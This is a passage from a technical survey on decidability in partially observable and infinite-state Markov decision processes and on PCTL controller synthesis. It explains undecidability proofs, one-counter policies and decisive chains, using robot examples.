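Suppose there is only one signal, so the controller learns nothing. A policy is then a fixed sequence of actions, or a random choice among such sequences. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) explains that these blind POMDPs are the same as probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. The actions are letters, and a finite sequence of them is a word. The probability that the automaton accepts a word is the probability that it ends in an accepting state after reading it. To turn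 this into a reachability problem, we add an action "stop" that leads from accepting states to the goal and from all others to the pit. Some policy then reaches the goal with probability at least one half if and only if the automaton accepts some word with probability at least one half. Randomising doesn't help, because a random policy's probability of reaching the goal is an average over fixed sequences, and an average can't exceed all the numbers that go into it.

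Gimbert and Oualhadj (2010) gave a short proof that no algorithm can decide this for every automaton. It uses Post's correspondence problem, which starts from a list of pairs of binary words. The task is to decide whether there is a non-empty sequence of these pairs, with repetition allowed, for which joining the left words gives the same string as joining the right words. For example, the list (1, 110), (101, 1) has a solution, because taking the pairs in this order gives 1 followed by 101 on the left and 110 followed by 1 on the right, and both strings are 1101. No algorithm solves the problem for every list, because one can encode any computer program as a list that has a solution exactly if the program halts.

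The proof builds an automaton from the list in four steps:

1. Turn strings into probabilities. Read as a binary fraction, 1101 becomes 0.1101, which is 13/16. An automaton with states 0 and 1 can produce this number. It starts in state 0 and processes the digits from last to first. For each digit, it tosses a fair coin. On heads it stays where it is, and on tails it moves to the state with the same name as the digit. For 1101, the probability of being in state 1 is 0.5 after one digit, then 0.25, then 0.625 and finally 0.8125, which is 13/16.
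2. Let the controller choose the pairs. Each action stands for one pair, and the controller enters its sequence from back to front. One two-state automaton processes the left words and ends in state 1 with probability φ. Another processes the right words and ends in state 1 with probability ψ. The strings are equal exactly if φ = ψ, provided that neither ends in zeros, which don't affect a fraction. Inserting a 1 after every digit of every word takes care of this.
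3. Compare the two probabilities. A coin toss at the start decides which automaton counts. The combined automaton accepts if the left one ends in state 1 or the right one ends in state 0, whichever counts. Its acceptance probability is x = ½φ + ½(1 − ψ), which equals one half exactly if φ = ψ.
4. Turn the equation into a threshold. Run two independent copies of the combined automaton and accept if exactly one of them does. The acceptance probability is 2x(1 − x) = ½ − ½(φ − ψ)². This is one half if the strings are equal, and less if they are not.

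An algorithm for the threshold of one half would therefore solve Post's problem. Gimbert and Oualhadj's automaton accepts only if a particular copy accepts and the other rejects, which halves the probability and lowers the threshold to one quarter. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, points out that their write-up and Fijalkow's both fail to exclude the empty sequence, for which φ and ψ are both zero. Adding a start state fixes this.

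Rote also corrects Fijalkow's argument for the case where the probability must be more than the threshold, not just at least the threshold. After m actions, all acceptance probabilities are multiples of a unit that shrinks exponentially with m. An automaton can add one unit to the acceptance probability of every word. A probability equal to the threshold then exceeds it, but any lower probability still does not.

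In the example, choosing only the pair (1, 110) gives φ = 1/2 and ψ = 3/4, so the acceptance probability is 0.46875. If two strings first differ at the hundredth digit, the probability can be within about 2⁻²⁰⁰ of one half, so no fixed numerical precision is enough to distinguish a solution from a near miss.

The threshold problem is undecidable even without near misses. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, showed that without discounting of future rewards, even approximating the best result is undecidable. They also proved undecidability for avoiding bad states and for total and average rewards. Their proof follows earlier work by Condon and Lipton and uses two-counter machines instead of Post's problem. The controller has to enter a record of the machine's computation many times over. The automaton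 can't store the counters, so it uses coin tosses to test whether each step follows from the one before. Rote notes that, for any small ε, the construction can be arranged so that either some word has an acceptance probability above 1 − ε or every word has one below ε.

The threshold question is undecidable even for small models. In the follow-up *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2024) constructs a single automaton with seven states and five letters for which no algorithm can answer the threshold question for every starting distribution. But if "stop" is added to this automaton, the probability-one question can be decided for every starting distribution using a table with 127 entries, one for each possible support.

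Threshold questions can still be partly answered. If the task has a deadline of k steps, an algorithm can compare the finitely many deterministic policies, one of which is optimal. Without a deadline, increasingly long horizons give lower bounds that approach the true value, so a search will eventually confirm that some policy beats 0.99, if one does. But there is no general way to compute upper bounds that also approach the true value, so if no policy beats 0.99, the search may go on forever.

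### Limit-sure success depends on the numbers

Limit-sure reachability looks like a qualitative question, but Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that it is undecidable for blind POMDPs. Fijalkow explains the proof with a small automaton in which the controller sees nothing and has two actions:

| Hidden state | "Check" leads to | "Wait" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| start | good or bad, with probability 0.5 each | start |
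| good | the goal | good with probability x, start with 1 − x |
| bad | the pit | bad with probability 1 − x, start with x |

If the controller checks twice in a row, it succeeds with probability 0.5. If x is above one half, it can do better by waiting between checks, because the system is more likely to remain in the good state during a wait than in the bad one. For x = 0.6, twenty waits make the good state about 3,300 times as likely as the bad one. The system will probably have returned to the start by then, and the next check will begin another round. The controller repeats "check, then wait twenty times" until it has very probably finished, which takes roughly 55,000 rounds on average. More waits per round bring the probability of success as close to one as desired. But if x is one half or less, waiting never makes the good state more likely than the bad one, and no policy succeeds with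 probability above one half.

The highest achievable probability therefore jumps from one half to one as x passes one half. The transition graph stays the same, so no algorithm that uses only the graph can answer the limit-sure question.

This small case is easy to decide for a given x. To get an undecidable problem, Fijalkow replaces each wait with a run of another automaton on a word that the controller chooses. The good state survives if that automaton accepts, and the bad state survives if it rejects. Success is then limit-sure if some word has an acceptance probability above one half; otherwise, no policy succeeds with probability above one half. Any algorithm that could distinguish these two cases would solve the threshold problem.

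This difference can also arise without hidden states. *Taming denumerable Markov decision processes with decisiveness* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) studies infinite models, with visible states, of systems that send messages over unreliable channels. In these models too, almost-sure reachability is decidable but limit-sure reachability is not.

### Endless tasks can need unlimited memory

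Probability-one questions can also become undecidable when the task never ends. Suppose that after every choice of door, someone brings the robot with the noisy microphone back to the doors and moves the dock at random. The robot must keep choosing doors forever and make only finitely many wrong choices. This is a parity objective that assigns 1 to listening, 2 to a correct choice and 3 to a wrong one.

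The robot can meet it with probability one by waiting for a lead of 1 in the first round, 2 in the second, and so on. The probability of a wrong choice in round i is less than 1/4ⁱ. As in Doyen and Guha's example with ever longer stretches of attempts, these probabilities have a finite sum, but the policy needs unlimited memory. With finite memory, the probability of a wrong choice in a round can't fall below some positive number, so a robot that keeps choosing forever will almost surely make infinitely many wrong choices.

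Any probabilistic automaton can replace the listening in each round. The controller can then keep the number of failures finite with probability one if and only if it can make the probability of failure in a single round arbitrarily small. Whether it can do so is the limit-sure question, which is undecidable, so the probability-one question for parity objectives is undecidable too.

The almost-sure problem is undecidable even for coBüchi objectives, which use only two priorities. Baier, Bertrand and Größer proved this in 2008 for deterministic policies, and later work extended it to randomised ones. But the problem is decidable in exponential time for Büchi objectives, which only require the controller to reach the target infinitely often. For these, policies based on the support of the belief are enough.

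### Policies with finite memory

The undecidability proofs for probability-one questions rely on policies with infinite memory, which no real controller has. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) therefore considers only finite-memory policies, and gives an exponential-time algorithm for deciding whether one of them meets a parity objective with probability one. Threshold questions remain undecidable under the same restriction, since a controller needs only finite memory to enter a finite word.

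The search was hard to limit because a finite-memory policy may have any number of memory states. In some POMDPs with a coBüchi objective, a finite-memory policy succeeds with probability one, but no policy based only on the support does, even with randomisation. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol start from any successful finite-memory policy and merge memory states that play similar roles. In a merged state, the new policy picks at random among all the actions the old policy could have taken in the original memory states. They prove that this preserves success and leaves at most 2^(3·d·n) memory states for a POMDP with n states and d different numbers. For ten states and two numbers, this bound is about 10¹⁸, so it is more useful for the proof than for building controllers.

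A negative answer to the finite-memory question can be too pessimistic. In the repeated two-door task, a robot that always waits for a lead of 20 makes about one wrong choice in 1.1 trillion rounds. Over an infinite run it makes infinitely many wrong choices and so fails the objective with probability one, but it would probably never make one during its working life.

### POMDPs that reveal the state

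Another way to recover decidability is to restrict the models instead of the policies. With the noisy microphone, uncertainty about the state never ends. With the intermittent one, the robot eventually learns the state, and from then on its support contains as much information as its belief. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, define two classes of POMDPs in which this keeps happening:

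- In a weakly revealing POMDP, the controller can work out the exact state infinitely often with probability one, whatever policy it uses.
- In a strongly revealing POMDP, every transition has a positive probability of producing a signal that identifies the new state.

A typical weakly revealing system occasionally resets to a known state and signals the reset. The controller can wait a long time to learn the state. Belly and colleagues give a POMDP with n + 2 states in which it has no chance of doing so in fewer than 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

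Without revelations, the belief-support MDP gives wrong answers for parity objectives. In one counterexample, a system starts in q0 and almost surely reaches q1, which it should visit only finitely often. Because there is only one signal, the support is {q0, q1} from some point on. Analysing the belief-support MDP requires assigning a priority to this pair. If the pair gets the higher of its two states' priorities, it counts as good, although the system can't meet the objective with probability one. Using the lower priority gives wrong answers in other examples.

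In strongly revealing POMDPs, the belief-support MDP gives the correct answer for every parity objective. In weakly revealing ones, it does so for some parity objectives, and the general problem is undecidable.

Belly and colleagues also compared their algorithm with three standard reinforcement learning methods on a revealing version of a POMDP in which an agent must find out which of two doors hides a tiger. They gave the learning agents the current support as input and measured how long bad events went without a later good event to make up for them. None of the learned policies matched the computed one over 500 simulations. But they trained the agents for only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the comparison shows little about what longer training could achieve.

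The authors also suggest using their method to analyse any POMDP as if it occasionally revealed its state. They describe this as optimistic, and it gives the wrong answer for the noisy microphone. If listening also had a tiny chance of revealing the correct door for certain, the robot could succeed with probability one, but it cannot do so with the actual microphone.

*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that in strongly revealing models, limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide for parity objectives, and that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of success in exponential time. This approximation is enough to decide whether the highest probability reaches a threshold of 0.99, unless the true value is within the approximation error of 0.99.

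The algorithm first finds the target states, from which the controller could meet the parity objective with probability one if it knew the state. Asadi and colleagues show that the highest probability of meeting the objective equals the highest probability of reaching a target state and learning that it has been reached. To approximate this second probability, they consider a controller that picks at random among the actions that don't lower the best achievable probability. Within a fixed number of steps, this controller has at least a fixed chance of learning that it is in a target state or in a state from which no target is reachable. A long enough deadline therefore changes the result very little, and with a deadline it is enough to calculate values for a finite grid of beliefs.

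The following table compares the general case with the two restrictions. If the controller sees the state, all these questions take polynomial time.

| Question | Any POMDP, any policy | Any POMDP, finite-memory policies | Strongly revealing POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability or Büchi with probability one | exponential time | exponential time | exponential time |
| coBüchi or parity with probability one | undecidable | exponential time | exponential time |
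| Limit-sure reachability or parity | undecidable | undecidable | exponential time |
| Approximating the highest probability of reachability or parity | undecidable | undecidable | exponential time |

### Hidden states and uncertain probabilities together

Updating a belief requires exact transition probabilities, which engineers seldom have. A robust POMDP therefore combines the signals of a POMDP with the adversary and sets of distributions from robust MDPs.

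Latha, Reji and colleagues proved in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (August 2026) that robust POMDPs are equivalent to games in which two players with limited information take turns. They assume that each set of distributions is a polytope whose corners are listed in the model. To turn a robust POMDP into a game, they let the second player choose among the corners. This player can produce every other distribution in the set by randomising.

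The opposite translation, from games to robust POMDPs, is harder because the timing differs. In the game, the second player receives a new observation between the controller's move and its own, while the adversary in a robust POMDP chooses immediately after the controller's action. Latha and colleagues therefore insert an intermediate state before each of the second player's moves. The controller has only one action in that state, and the adversary receives the missing observation before choosing. Both translations increase the size of the model only linearly, so results about the games carry over to robust POMDPs.

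If the adversary sees the state, the results resemble those for ordinary POMDPs. Deciding almost-sure safety, reachability and Büchi objectives takes exponential time, but almost-sure coBüchi and parity objectives are undecidable, as are all threshold questions. If the requirement must hold on every possible run, deciding even parity objectives takes only exponential time. Probabilities then don't matter, so the controller can't benefit from making failures ever less likely.

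As of August 2026, nobody knows whether almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives are decidable when the adversary also receives only signals. An adversary with less information is weaker, but the analysis can be harder because the controller may succeed by exploiting what the adversary doesn't know.

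## Requirements about what remains possible: branching-time logic

No algorithm can decide every threshold question when states are hidden. Undecidability also arises for controllers that see every state when requirements can put one probability inside another, as in "with probability one, the robot always has a positive probability of getting back to its dock".

Nested requirements can express differences that requirements on single runs can't. Suppose a robot in a hall takes a lift to either the floor with its dock or a basement that it can't leave, each with probability 0.5. In one building, a single lift picks the floor at random after the robot gets in. In another, each floor has its own lift, and the robot is assigned to one at random while still in the hall. If the record of a run shows only "hall", "lift" and the final floor, both buildings produce the same runs with the same probabilities,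 so no requirement on single runs can distinguish them. But a robot in the lift always has a chance of reaching the dock in the first building, while in the second it has a chance only if it was assigned the dock's lift, which happens half the time. Logics that express such differences are called branching-time logics, because they describe the runs that could still branch off from a state.

### PCTL and PECTL*

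Hansson and Jonsson's probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is widely used for verifying MDPs, as *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes. Its basic building block is a formula such as P≥0.95[eventually solved], which holds in a state if the runs from that state reach "solved" with probability at least 0.95. Such a formula can appear inside another one:

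- P=1[always P>0[eventually dock]] is the requirement about getting back to the dock.
- P>0.99[for m steps, if the battery is empty, then P=1[recharged within n steps]] is close to an example that Song, Feng and Zhang (2015), in *Planning for Stochastic Games with Co-safe Objectives*, give for a robot with a lifetime of m steps.

PCTL allows only simple patterns inside the brackets, such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The richer logic PECTL* allows any pattern that a Büchi automaton can recognise, which covers every omega-regular requirement. A formula is qualitative if all its bounds are 0 or 1.

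### Checking a finite chain

A fixed policy with finite memory produces a finite Markov chain, on which a PCTL formula can be checked in polynomial time. The algorithm checks inner formulas first. In the five-state example with the ramp and the pit, let the policy choose "try" in s0 and "wait" in s1, and let the requirement be P=1[always P>0[eventually g]]. A graph search finds that the inner formula holds in s0, s2 and g. The algorithm then finds that the run stays within these three states with probability one only from s0 and g. State s2 fails because the robot may go on to s1, where it waits forever. Inner formulas with thresholds strictly between 0 and 1 require solving linear equations instead.

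On a finite chain, this requirement is equivalent to a probability-one property. The dock remains possible from every state that the run can reach exactly when the robot visits it infinitely often with probability one. With infinite memory, this equivalence can fail. Suppose a robot retires to its dock with probability 1/4 on the first morning, 1/16 on the second, 1/64 on the third, and so on. Docking always remains possible, but the probability that the robot never docks is about 0.69.

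### One policy for the whole formula

Synthesis requires a single policy under which the whole formula holds. Model checkers that evaluate PCTL directly on an MDP solve a different problem, because they may use a different policy for each probability operator, as *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2022) points out. From s0, for example, "always try" reaches g with probability one and "rush" reaches the pit x with positive probability, but no single policy does both.

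Sometimes an engineer wants separate policies. If a human operator can take over a stranded robot, the robot only has to stay in states from which *some* policy reaches the dock. A graph search finds these states, and the safety procedure can then bring the robot to the dock. The problem becomes hard when the same controller has to do its work and also meet the requirements about what remains possible under its own policy.

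Such a controller may need to randomise. If a robot can go to room u or room v, the requirement "P>0[next u] and P>0[next v]" rules out every deterministic policy. The controller may also need memory, and sometimes no finite amount is enough.

### When all bounds are 0 or 1

*Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera, 2008) proves that synthesis for qualitative requirements is decidable even if the policy may use the whole history. The problem is EXPTIME-complete for PCTL and 2-EXPTIME-complete for PECTL*. For a fixed formula, synthesis takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The same bounds apply to checking that every policy meets a requirement, since this means that no policy meets its negation.

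Nesting is part of the difficulty. *Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) considers parity objectives that must hold surely, almost surely, with positive probability or on at least one run. Its algorithm decides any Boolean combination of these objectives in Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class whose problems can be solved with polynomial memory.

*Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2006) showed that finite memory suffices for formulas built from "eventually with probability one", "eventually with positive probability" and "always with probability one". The requirement about getting back to the dock is one such formula. Adding "always with positive probability" can make infinite memory necessary.

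#### A policy with one counter

This cleaning robot example is adapted from one in the 2008 paper. In each round, the robot leaves the hall to clean one of two wards, then returns.

| Action in the hall | Outcome of the round |
|---|---|
| clean A | noise in A with probability 0.75, no noise with 0.25 |
| clean B | noise in B with probability 0.75, no noise with 0.25 |

Whenever ward A is quiet, it must have a positive probability of staying quiet forever, and the same must hold for ward B. In PCTL, the requirement for ward A is P=1[always (if A is quiet, then P>0[always A is quiet])].

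A robot that always cleans B meets the requirement for A but not the one for B. No finite-memory policy meets both. A finite-memory policy produces a finite chain, in which the run eventually enters a set of states that all recur with probability one. If the robot ever cleans A in this set, noise in A also recurs with probability one, so A has no chance of staying quiet forever. The same holds for B. Since the robot has to clean one of them, at least one requirement fails.

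A policy with a counter meets both requirements:

1. Start by cleaning B, with the counter at 1.
2. Add 1 after each round with noise and subtract 1 after each round without.
3. When the counter reaches 0, switch to the other ward and set the counter back to 1.

Between switches, the counter follows a random walk that goes up with probability 0.75 and down with probability 0.25. Let r be the probability that it ever reaches one below its current value. Either it falls immediately, or it rises and then has to fall by a total of two, so r = 0.25 + 0.75·r². The relevant solution is r = 1/3, because the walk drifts upwards. From a counter value of k, the walk reaches 0 with probability (1/3)ᵏ.

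Suppose the robot is cleaning B and the counter is at k. Ward A stays quiet forever with probability at least 1 − (1/3)ᵏ, which is at least 2/3. Ward B can also become quiet forever. With probability 0.25ᵏ, the next k rounds are all silent, so the counter reaches 0 and the robot switches to A, where it then stays forever with probability 2/3. Both outcomes therefore have positive probability, and the same argument applies with the wards exchanged.

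Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera call this a one-counter policy. It has finite memory plus one counter, which it can raise or lower by one and test for zero. They proved that whenever some policy meets a qualitative PECTL* requirement, a one-counter policy does too, and they showed how to construct it.

The example also shows that an outcome can count as possible even when its probability is tiny. The robot switches wards at least n times with probability (1/3)ⁿ, so it almost surely settles on one ward and makes noise there in three quarters of all rounds. When the counter is at 20, the chance that this ward will stay quiet from then on is less than one in a trillion, but the policy still meets the requirement.

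#### Why the exact probabilities matter

Because the counter policy has infinite memory, its success can depend on the exact probabilities as well as the transition graph. If each round caused noise with probability 0.5, the transition graph would be the same, but the counter would follow a fair random walk, which reaches 0 with probability one. The robot would then keep switching, there would almost surely be noise in both wards infinitely often, and the policy would fail both requirements.

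The robot would still succeed in that building if it added 2 after each noisy round, because the counter would drift upwards again and a long enough series of silent rounds would still bring it to 0. An engineer who knows only that the probability of noise is at least 0.1, and that silence is possible, could have the robot add 10. So a rough lower bound is enough in this example, but the engineer has to choose the policy to suit it.

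The probabilities a policy chooses can also matter. In a second example, the robot must have a positive probability of staying in service forever, and on every morning of that service it must have a positive probability of never going out again. Retiring with probability 1/4 each morning fails, because the robot then eventually retires with probability one. Retiring with probabilities 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, on successive mornings, works. Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera show that every successful policy here uses positive probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Their one-counter policies can therefore use the counter to set probabilities, for example 4⁻ᶜ when the counter is at c.

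#### How the algorithm finds a policy

The algorithm first adds automata to the MDP to track the subformulas. In each state, the policy also selects which subformulas it must make true. The algorithm then checks whether some policy can make true every subformula it selects.

If every promise is to achieve something with probability one, the problem reduces to a Büchi objective and finite memory is enough. For promises of positive probability, the algorithm searches for "entry points", situations in which a finite-memory policy could keep one such promise with probability one without breaking any of the probability-one promises. Each promise of positive probability needs a path to an entry point. The final policy rotates among the finite-memory policies for the different entry points, as the robot rotates between wards, and uses the counter to give each policy some chance of running forever.

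### When other thresholds are allowed

A single threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is enough to make the problem undecidable. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues proved this for formulas whose only such threshold is "eventually, with probability exactly 5/8". Any other number in that range would also work.

The problem is also much harder than most undecidable problems. If a program halts, we can confirm it by running the program. For PCTL synthesis, no general search can confirm every positive answer, nor can any confirm every negative one. The problem would remain undecidable even if we had a device that solved the halting problem, a second device that solved it for programs using the first, and so on for any finite number of devices.

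The problem is complete for the first level of the analytical hierarchy, written Σ¹₁. This level consists of questions about whether some infinite object, such as an infinite sequence of numbers, meets a condition expressible in ordinary arithmetic. Here the infinite object is the policy, which must specify a choice after each of infinitely many histories. "Complete" means that every such question can be translated into a question about PCTL synthesis.

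The proof starts from a simple computer with two counters, whose program sometimes allows a choice between two next instructions. Deciding whether it can execute its first instruction infinitely often is known to be Σ¹₁-complete. In the MDP, a policy can encode such a computation step by step, representing a counter's value by the number of times it picks a certain action. The formula then has to ensure that each step follows from the last.

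Suppose a counter should keep its value, and the policy writes V before the step and U after it. The construction marks certain states so that the probability of reaching one of them is

(3/8 + 2^−(V+6)) + (1/8 − 2^−(U+6)) + 1/8.

This equals 5/8 if and only if U = V. Similar sums check that a counter has gone up or down by one. The rest of the formula needs only the bounds 0 and 1. So some policy satisfies the formula if and only if the computer has a computation of the required kind.

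The problem remains undecidable when policies are restricted to finite memory, but a program can then confirm any positive answer by going through these policies one by one and checking the finite chain that each produces.

A related problem is deciding whether a PCTL formula holds in some Markov chain. It was open for 30 years until Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, proved that it is also at least as hard as every Σ¹₁ problem. No system of proof rules can therefore derive exactly the PCTL formulas that are true in every chain. As with synthesis, the problem is easier for qualitative PCTL, where it is EXPTIME-complete.

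### Thresholds that remain decidable

#### Memoryless policies

Restricting the controller to memoryless policies makes every PCTL requirement decidable.

| Policies | Only bounds 0 and 1 | Any bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Memoryless, randomised | NP-complete | exponential time |
| Whole history | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable (Σ¹₁-complete) |

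An MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so an algorithm can guess one and check the resulting chain. If the policy can randomise, its unknown probabilities become variables in a formula about real numbers, which an algorithm can decide. These probabilities may have to be irrational. In an example from Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, three probabilities must have pairwise products of 1/2, so each must be 1/√2. Their paper gives a polynomial bound on the memory an algorithm needs for memoryless randomised policies, but Bordais and colleagues found that the proof it cites only establishes an exponential bound on time.

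#### Short deadlines, repeated forever

Bordais and colleagues study requirements such as "at every point of every run, the probability of reaching a good state within five steps is at least 0.95". Their logic also allows comparisons between probabilities. They give a doubly exponential-time algorithm for deterministic policies that may use the whole history. Such a policy can behave in only finitely many ways within five steps. The problem is undecidable for randomised policies, which can behave in infinitely many ways.

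#### Co-safe requirements

A requirement is co-safe if, whenever it is true, a finite part of the tree of possible runs is enough to confirm it. For example, "the problem is eventually solved with probability more than 0.95" is co-safe, because if it is true, the probability that the problem has been solved exceeds 0.95 after finitely many steps. The same requirement with "at least 0.95" is not co-safe, because the probability might reach 0.95 only in the limit. The requirement that the robot can always get back to the dock isn't co-safe either, but it becomes co-safe if "always" is limited to the robot's lifetime.

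For deterministic policies with full memory, Song and colleagues give a triply exponential-time algorithm that unfolds the MDP to a limited depth and tries all policies on the resulting tree. They also state that the problem is decidable for randomised policies. They show that if any policy succeeds, then so does one whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/D, for some whole number D. A search can therefore find a successful policy if there is one, but it would need an upper limit on D to establish that there is none, and the paper does not give one.

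#### Safety requirements

Safe PCTL contains the opposite kind of requirement, where a finite part of the tree is enough to reveal a violation. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lists the decidability of synthesis for all of safe PCTL as an open problem. It gives an algorithm for a part of safe PCTL called continuing PCTL, in which a promise can be postponed as long as certain basic conditions continue to hold. The paper also lists the problem for full PCTL as open, but the 2006 theorem settles it, since the theorem's formulas use only standard PCTL operators.

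One of their examples shows why nesting matters for safety. A robot can take one of two routes:

- On the first, it is safe for good with probability 1/2, and otherwise faces a gamble that it survives with probability 1/2. It avoids danger with probability 3/4.
- On the second, it faces a single gamble that it survives with probability 2/3.

The first route gives the robot a better chance of avoiding danger. But suppose we require that, with probability at least 7/12, the robot never enters a state from which its chance of avoiding danger is below 7/12. The first route fails because half the time it leads to a state where this chance is only 1/2. The second route meets the requirement because the robot avoids such states with probability 2/3.

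The algorithm is a form of value iteration. For each state, it stores combinations of guarantees that some policy can meet, each consisting of the subformulas that hold and lower bounds on the probabilities. It starts with the guarantees that a policy can meet with probability one by maintaining the basic conditions forever. In each round, it computes which guarantees a policy can meet from each state, given those that can be met from the next states. The resulting policy stores its current guarantees and updates them after every move.

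Ohlmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small grids with slippery floors, one of 7 by 7 cells and the other of 9 by 10. A cell was high-risk if, starting from it, the robot had a probability below 0.6 of avoiding the unsafe edges on the way to its goal. The robot had to maximise its probability of never visiting a high-risk cell. On the smaller grid, the best policy used the corridor on the right, which raised the average risk of reaching an unsafe edge but made the robot less likely to pass through high-risk cells.

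Every policy that the algorithm returns is correct, and the algorithm is certain to find one if the requirement could still be met with every bound slightly higher. A bound of exactly 1 cannot be raised, so this guarantee does not cover probability-one requirements, and the algorithm may miss a policy that meets them. If no policy exists, the published loop never stops.

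## Models with infinitely many states

The cleaning robot's counter turned a finite model into an infinite chain, so the robot's success depended on the exact probability of noise. The same dependence arises without any policy when the model itself has infinitely many states, for example because a queue or counter has no upper limit.

Suppose a robot may go to its dock once it has no delivery jobs left. At each step, either a new job arrives, with probability x, or the robot finishes one. The number of jobs then follows a random walk on 0, 1, 2 and so on, which stops at 0. By the same argument as for the cleaning robot's counter, the probability r that the number of jobs ever falls to one below its current value satisfies r = (1 − x) + x·r². r is the smaller solution, which is 1 if x is at most one half and (1 − x)/x otherwise.

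| Probability of a new job | Probability of finishing, starting with one job | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.51 | 0.96 | infinite |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | infinite |

All four walks have the same transition graph, so searching the graph cannot determine whether the probability is one. A small error in x can also change the answer. When x rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the probability falls only from 1 to 0.96, which still meets a threshold of 0.95 but no longer satisfies the probability-one requirement.

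The proof for finite models relied on a fixed number of steps n and a fixed c > 0 such that, from any state, the run reaches the goal within n steps with probability at least c. At x = 0.6, every transition still has a probability of at least 0.4, but finishing from k jobs takes at least k steps, so no n works for every k. The probability of ever finishing from k jobs is (2/3)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. The row for 0.5 shows a second difference from finite models, because the run finishes with probability one but the average waiting time is infinite. In a finite model, a goal that the run reaches with probability one also has a finite average waiting time.

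Capping the list doesn't remove the problem. If the robot refuses new jobs once it has 100, the chain is finite and the robot finishes with probability one even at x = 0.6. But starting with one job, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps on average. The infinite model, in which the probability of finishing is two thirds, better describes what the robot will do.

### Decisive Markov chains

Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr (2007), in *Decisive Markov Chains*, identified a property that makes graph reasoning valid again. A state is hopeless if no path leads from it to the target. A chain is decisive for a target if, from every state, the run almost surely reaches either the target or a hopeless state. Every finite chain is decisive for every target. The walk at x = 0.6 is not decisive for the empty list, because it has no hopeless states and yet, starting from one job, it never reaches the target with probability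 one third. The same walk is decisive for the target "ten or more jobs".

In a decisive chain, the run reaches the target with probability one exactly when no path leads to a hopeless state before visiting the target. If such a path exists, the run follows it with positive probability and then never reaches the target. If none exists, the run almost surely reaches the target, because in a decisive chain it almost surely visits either the target or a hopeless state. Similarly, the run visits the target infinitely often with probability one exactly when it can't reach a hopeless state at all.

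Decisiveness also lets an algorithm approximate the probability of reaching the target. The algorithm explores all paths from the start to increasing depth. It adds the probability of each path that reaches the target to "yes", and that of each path that enters a hopeless state, from which the target can't be reached, to "no". It stops when the two sums total at least 1 − ε, because "yes" is then within ε of the true probability. In a decisive chain the total tends to 1, so the algorithm always stops. On the walk at x = 0.6, starting from one job, "yes" approaches two thirds and "no" stays at zero, so the algorithm runs forever for any ε below one third. The algorithm also has to recognise hopeless states, so it needs a way to decide ordinary reachability in an infinite graph, as *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) points out.

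### Lossy channels

Suppose a robot sends "open" messages to a door through a queue with no length limit. At each step, every message in the queue is lost with probability λ, independently of the others. Then either the robot sends another "open" or the door reads the first message, if that is an "open". The queue starts with L outdated messages at the front, which the door can't read and which block the rest until they are lost.

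This queue loses messages at a rate proportional to its length, whereas the robot with the job list finishes jobs one at a time however many are waiting. Since at most one message arrives per step, a queue with more than 1/λ messages shrinks on average. The run therefore returns to the finite set of short queues infinitely often with probability one. Supermartingale certificates turn drift arguments like this one into a general method of proof.

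A finite attractor is a finite set of states that the run almost surely reaches from every state. Any chain with a finite attractor is decisive for every target. A run that never enters a state from which the target is unreachable almost surely keeps returning to attractor states from which it can still reach the target. There are finitely many such states, so their probabilities of reaching the target have a minimum α > 0. The probability of returning k times and still missing the target is at most (1 − α)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

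The door example has no hopeless states, because the queue can always lose all its messages, after which the robot can send a new "open" and the door can read it. The door therefore opens with probability one, for every L and every λ strictly between 0 and 1. If the robot could give up while the queue was empty, the probability would be less than one. In some older models, however, the queue can lose at most one message per step, which makes it resemble the job list. Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr note that those models have a finite attractor if the probability of loss is above one half.

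An algorithm can search this infinite graph because extra messages never prevent the system from reaching the target. The queue can lose them, and the system can then continue without them. The set of states from which the target is reachable is therefore upward-closed, which means that adding messages to the queues of any state in the set gives another state in the set. By Higman's lemma, a finite list of minimal queues describes any such set, and a backward search from the target completes this list after finitely many rounds.

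### Counters, populations and the depth of the search

Chains driven by counters need not have a finite attractor, as the job list shows. But they are decisive for upward-closed targets, such as "ten or more jobs", where adding to a counter never takes the system out of the target. The backward search stops after some number of rounds k, so any state that isn't hopeless is at most k steps from the target. Each transition has a probability of at least some fixed p, so the system reaches the target from any such state with probability at least pᵏ. This argument doesn't apply to the empty list because that target is not upward-closed.

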